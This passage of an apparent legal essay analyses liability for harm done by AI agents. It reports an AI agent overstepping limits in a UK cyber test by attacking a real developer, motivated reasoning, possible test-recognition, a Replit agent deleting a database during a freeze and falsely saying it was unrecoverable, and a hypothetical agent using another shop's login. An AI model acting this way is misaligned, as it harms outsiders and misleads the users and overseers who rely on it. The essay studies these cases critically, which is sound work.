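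Martin's argument is stronger. AISI had a good override, since it could stop every run within an hour, but for three days nobody knew there was a reason to use it. AISI's reply that its settings do not reflect how the public gets these models is also weaker than it sounds for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies the model to invited organisations without the filters built into Fable 5, the version on general sale.

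If the harmful change had gone through, its victims would have had a strong argument that AISI was negligent, because harm to outsiders is a foreseeable result of giving a hacking agent access to the open internet. A prosecution would have been much harder, because the main offences in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 require a person to know that the access or act is unauthorised, and nobody at AISI knew what the agent was doing until 28 July. If staff had left it running out of curiosity after that, they would have been in Miller's position, aware of a danger they had created and able to end it.

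Regulators can act even if nobody has suffered a loss. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In AISI's test, by contrast, the agent used a connection it had been given. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the EU's AI Act. If those lawyers are wrong, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

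### How far the training was at fault

AISI lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so it tried to answer this question by replaying the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put ten models into a simulated copy of the test with no internet connection and ran each one 225 times. In some versions they added as many as 16 clarifications to the agent's notes.

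Those notes matter because a model can't hold all of a long task in its context, so the agent periodically writes itself a summary and continues from that, a process called compaction. In the original run, the summary had misleadingly used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. Deutscher quotes Anthropic's hypothesis that such notes gave the attack "momentum" by implying that somebody had already approved it. If so, the agent was by then working partly from instructions it had written itself, which neither AISI nor Anthropic had seen.

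Removing the misleading words did not solve the problem. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, it said the attack would harm a real person. It sometimes carried on even though the notes made clear that the developer was real and that it should not attack him. When it argued that he was simulated, its reasons were poor. One was that the computer's clock showed 2026, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June of that year. Its errors all favoured the conclusion that let it finish the task, which Järviniemi and colleagues describe as a form of motivated reasoning.

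They also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and most of the others in fewer than 10%. When Mythos 5 did not try, the main reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them complete tasks, but they call their evidence indirect.

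Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5.1, attempted delivery in only 0.3% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. AISI cannot rule out that newer models behave well because they recognise that their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models mentioned it much more often.

The disagreement would matter in court. Someone suing over a product's design usually wants to show that the maker could have built a safer one, and Mythos 5.1 looks like proof of that unless it merely recognises tests. US federal courts also generally bar claimants from using a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, though they may admit evidence of the improvement if the maker denies that it was feasible.

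### A database deleted during a freeze

The user in the AISI test arguably left too much unsaid, but Jason Lemkin, a software investor, gave an explicit order. In July 2025, while building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit, he ordered a freeze, meaning no further changes. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him, falsely, that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to restore it.

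Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one. Replit was mostly at fault, because it could have made the deletion impossible by withholding access, while Lemkin could only type an instruction and hope that the model would follow it. The model's developer had some responsibility for an agent that ignored a plain order and then misinformed its user, but a deployer that knows models sometimes do this shouldn't make a typed order the only protection.

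No court considered the matter. Replit took responsibility for the deletion because it wanted to keep a customer and had to deal with a public complaint. Those pressures would not have helped a stranger whose data the agent had destroyed.

### The law in December 2026

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose from a chatbot's wrong answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel. When he asked for the fare difference, the airline refused and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

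The member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal who heard the case took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed Moffatt about C$650, plus interest and fees. The ruling is sensible but limited, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts. Moffatt was also a customer relying on information meant for him, whereas the developer attacked on GitHub had no dealings with AISI or Anthropic.

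California has since put the main point into a statute that also protects strangers. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Judge Sherman made much the same objection in 1840 to the idea that an owner could escape blame for his gun by walking away from it.

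AB 316 bars a deployer from arguing "The agent did it, not us", but it creates no new liability. The claimant must still prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame. These defences may bring the agent's independence back into the case. For example, a deployer can argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent with those permissions to act as it did. Allowing this argument seems right, because it concerns the deployer's own care, but judges will have to distinguish it from the barred one.

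The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put Directive 2024/2853 into national law. Its strict product-liability rules, which would help a patient whose AI heart alarm a cut-off had silenced, cover software, including agents. Several provisions fit agents well:

- A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from something still under its control, such as an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety.
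- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A deployer that retrains a model for its own purposes might do so.
- A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes the defect. A court may also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

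The mine treaties and section 31 of the 1861 Act also made continuing control a ground for responsibility. A software company can alter a product after selling it, so it is more like a landowner whose trap is still in his wood than a gunsmith who has sold a gun.

However, the Directive excludes much of the harm agents currently do. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. Lemkin's business database would not qualify, and neither would the hours volunteers spent examining malicious code.

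A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims outside those limits if they were based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. Most EU claims over purely financial harm caused by an agent therefore depend on the negligence and contract laws of the 27 member states.

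### Negligence, strict liability or the rules for employees

Scholars have proposed several rules to fill the gaps in these laws. A negligence rule would require the least change to existing law. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because an AI program has no intentions, the law should judge its conduct by objective standards and hold the people who design and use it to a duty of reasonable care. Companies would then have a reason to take precautions, because doing so would protect them from liability.

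A well-known American test for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the firm that supplies the bicycle shop's agent handles 100,000 orders a month, and one order in 20,000 goes badly wrong and costs a stranger $400. That makes five incidents and $2,000 of harm a month. Limiting agents to a list of approved sellers would cost $500 a month and cut the rate to one in 200,000, or $200 of harm. The list would prevent $1,800 of harm for $500, so the firm is negligent without it. Having a person check each order for $1 would cost another $100,000 a month and prevent at most the remaining $200 of harm, so the firm need not do that.

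Once the firm has its list, it pays nothing for the one incident that still happens every two months, and the stranger bears the loss. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) raises a separate problem, which is that negligence depends on what a person could foresee, and users cannot be expected to understand the statistics that link their actions to the results. This argument is strongest for users like the shop owner. It is weaker for developers, who run the tests, and weaker still for a developer that has published a warning about its own model.

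Strict liability would make someone pay for the remaining incidents too. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives the standard economic argument that a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to consider how much of an activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it. In the example, the firm would owe $200 a month even with its list, and might stop offering agents for jobs worth less than the harm they do. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) recommends strict liability for accidents by autonomous machines that nobody can explain. He would let courts treat the companies that built such a machine as a common enterprise, so the injured person would not have to work out which of them made the mistake.

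Gabriel Weil would apply strict liability to advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he adds that courts should award punitive damages when an accident shows that a company risked a disaster too large for anyone to insure or pay for. The July test shows a limit of this idea, because a vigilant volunteer prevented the harm and so, however alarming the conduct, there was no substantial injury to support such an award.

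The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful products, because a developer would pay for every harm its agents do but collect only part of the benefit. This is a reasonable concern for small firms and free software, but less so for a large developer, which can insure, charge more, or limit what its agents may do. A harder problem is that a court must decide whose activity caused the harm, when an agent's theft may have depended on a user's instruction, a deployer's permissions and a developer's training.

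Under employment law, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) argues by analogy that the person for whom an AI acts should pay for the harm it does. The analogy suits agents that do harm in order to complete their task. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who leaked colleagues' pay records, because he was pursuing a grudge rather than doing his job. As far as AISI could tell, Mythos 5 was trying to do the job it had been given.

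The analogy is weaker in other respects. An employer is usually liable for a wrong that an employee committed, but a program cannot commit a wrong, which also made it difficult to apply command responsibility to drones. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006) classes programs as instruments of the people who use them. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard could fill this gap, since a court can ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the program did. A more practical objection is that an employer can interview, train and dismiss its staff, while the shop owner has bought an agent whose training she cannot inspect. The employment rule would make her liable even though she has the least power to prevent the harm.

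*Robots as Animals* (Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu, 2009) compares robots with animals. In much of the common-law world, a dog's keeper is strictly liable for a bite if he knew that the dog was dangerous, and otherwise liable only if he was careless. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a published warning that a model sometimes acts destructively would make both the developer who wrote it and the deployer who read it strictly liable. Developers would also have a reason to test less, unless the law required them to test.

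The spring gun is the right comparison for only a few cases, because its owner wanted it to hurt somebody or at least knew that it would. Most people who set up an agent don't want it to hurt anyone, so they are closer to State Rail's managers than to the Brineys. But if someone sets up an agent to attack whoever opens a certain file, the spring gun cases apply with little adjustment.

### Fifty inner tubes

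Suppose the bicycle shop's stock falls to nine tubes on a Sunday night. The owner's instruction was to order fifty more, but her usual wholesaler has sold out. The deployer, the firm that supplies the agent, has let it read her whole mailbox and place orders without approval. The agent finds another shop's login for a second wholesaler in an old message and uses it to order the tubes. They arrive on Tuesday, and the second wholesaler bills the other shop $400.

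Nobody has clearly committed a crime at this point, because no person knew about the login. But the owner cannot keep goods obtained this way without paying for them, even if she knew nothing when they arrived. The other shop may therefore recover its $400 from her, or have the wholesaler cancel the bill. If she learns the truth and puts the goods on sale anyway, English law can treat that as theft. The rules differ on who bears the cost if the other shop also spent $3,000 investigating the break-in.

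| Rule | Shop owner (user) | Supplying firm (deployer) | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably not careless, since the instruction was ordinary | Careless, because it gave wide access with no list of sellers or approval step | Careless if it knew of the tendency and did too little about it |
| California's AB 316 | Cannot blame the agent's autonomy | Same | Same |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Not a manufacturer | No claim, because a business has lost money | Same |
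| Weil's strict liability | Probably not liable | Possibly liable for deploying the model | Liable, if theft is among the dangers that justify the rule |
| Vladeck's common enterprise | Outside the enterprise | Liable jointly with the developer | Liable jointly with the deployer |
| Employment rule, by analogy | Liable, because the agent was doing her reordering | Liable only if the agent counts as its worker | Probably not liable |

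Even the negligence claim against the deployer could fail, because courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers, however careless the defendant. The other shop might then have to rely on laws about computer intrusion or data protection. If the agent had instead wiped a private customer's family photographs while getting into the wholesaler's system, European law would let the customer claim from the manufacturer of the defective software without proving fault, provided the software went on the market after 9 December 2026.

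The most defensible combination of rules for this case is to make the deployer pay the other shop first, then let the deployer recover a share from the developer if the model was at fault. The deployer could have prevented the theft at the lowest cost, and it can agree on the shares in advance in its contract with the developer. The owner should pay for the tubes she keeps, but making her pay for the investigation would do little to prevent another theft.

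She would, however, be reckless if she had been warned that the agent sometimes used other people's accounts and had then told it to get the tubes by any means necessary, because she would have known what the instruction might lead to. If the warning had gone only to the supplying firm, and the firm had left the agent's access to her mailbox unchanged, the firm would be reckless instead, and she would have no more reason to expect the theft than in the original case.
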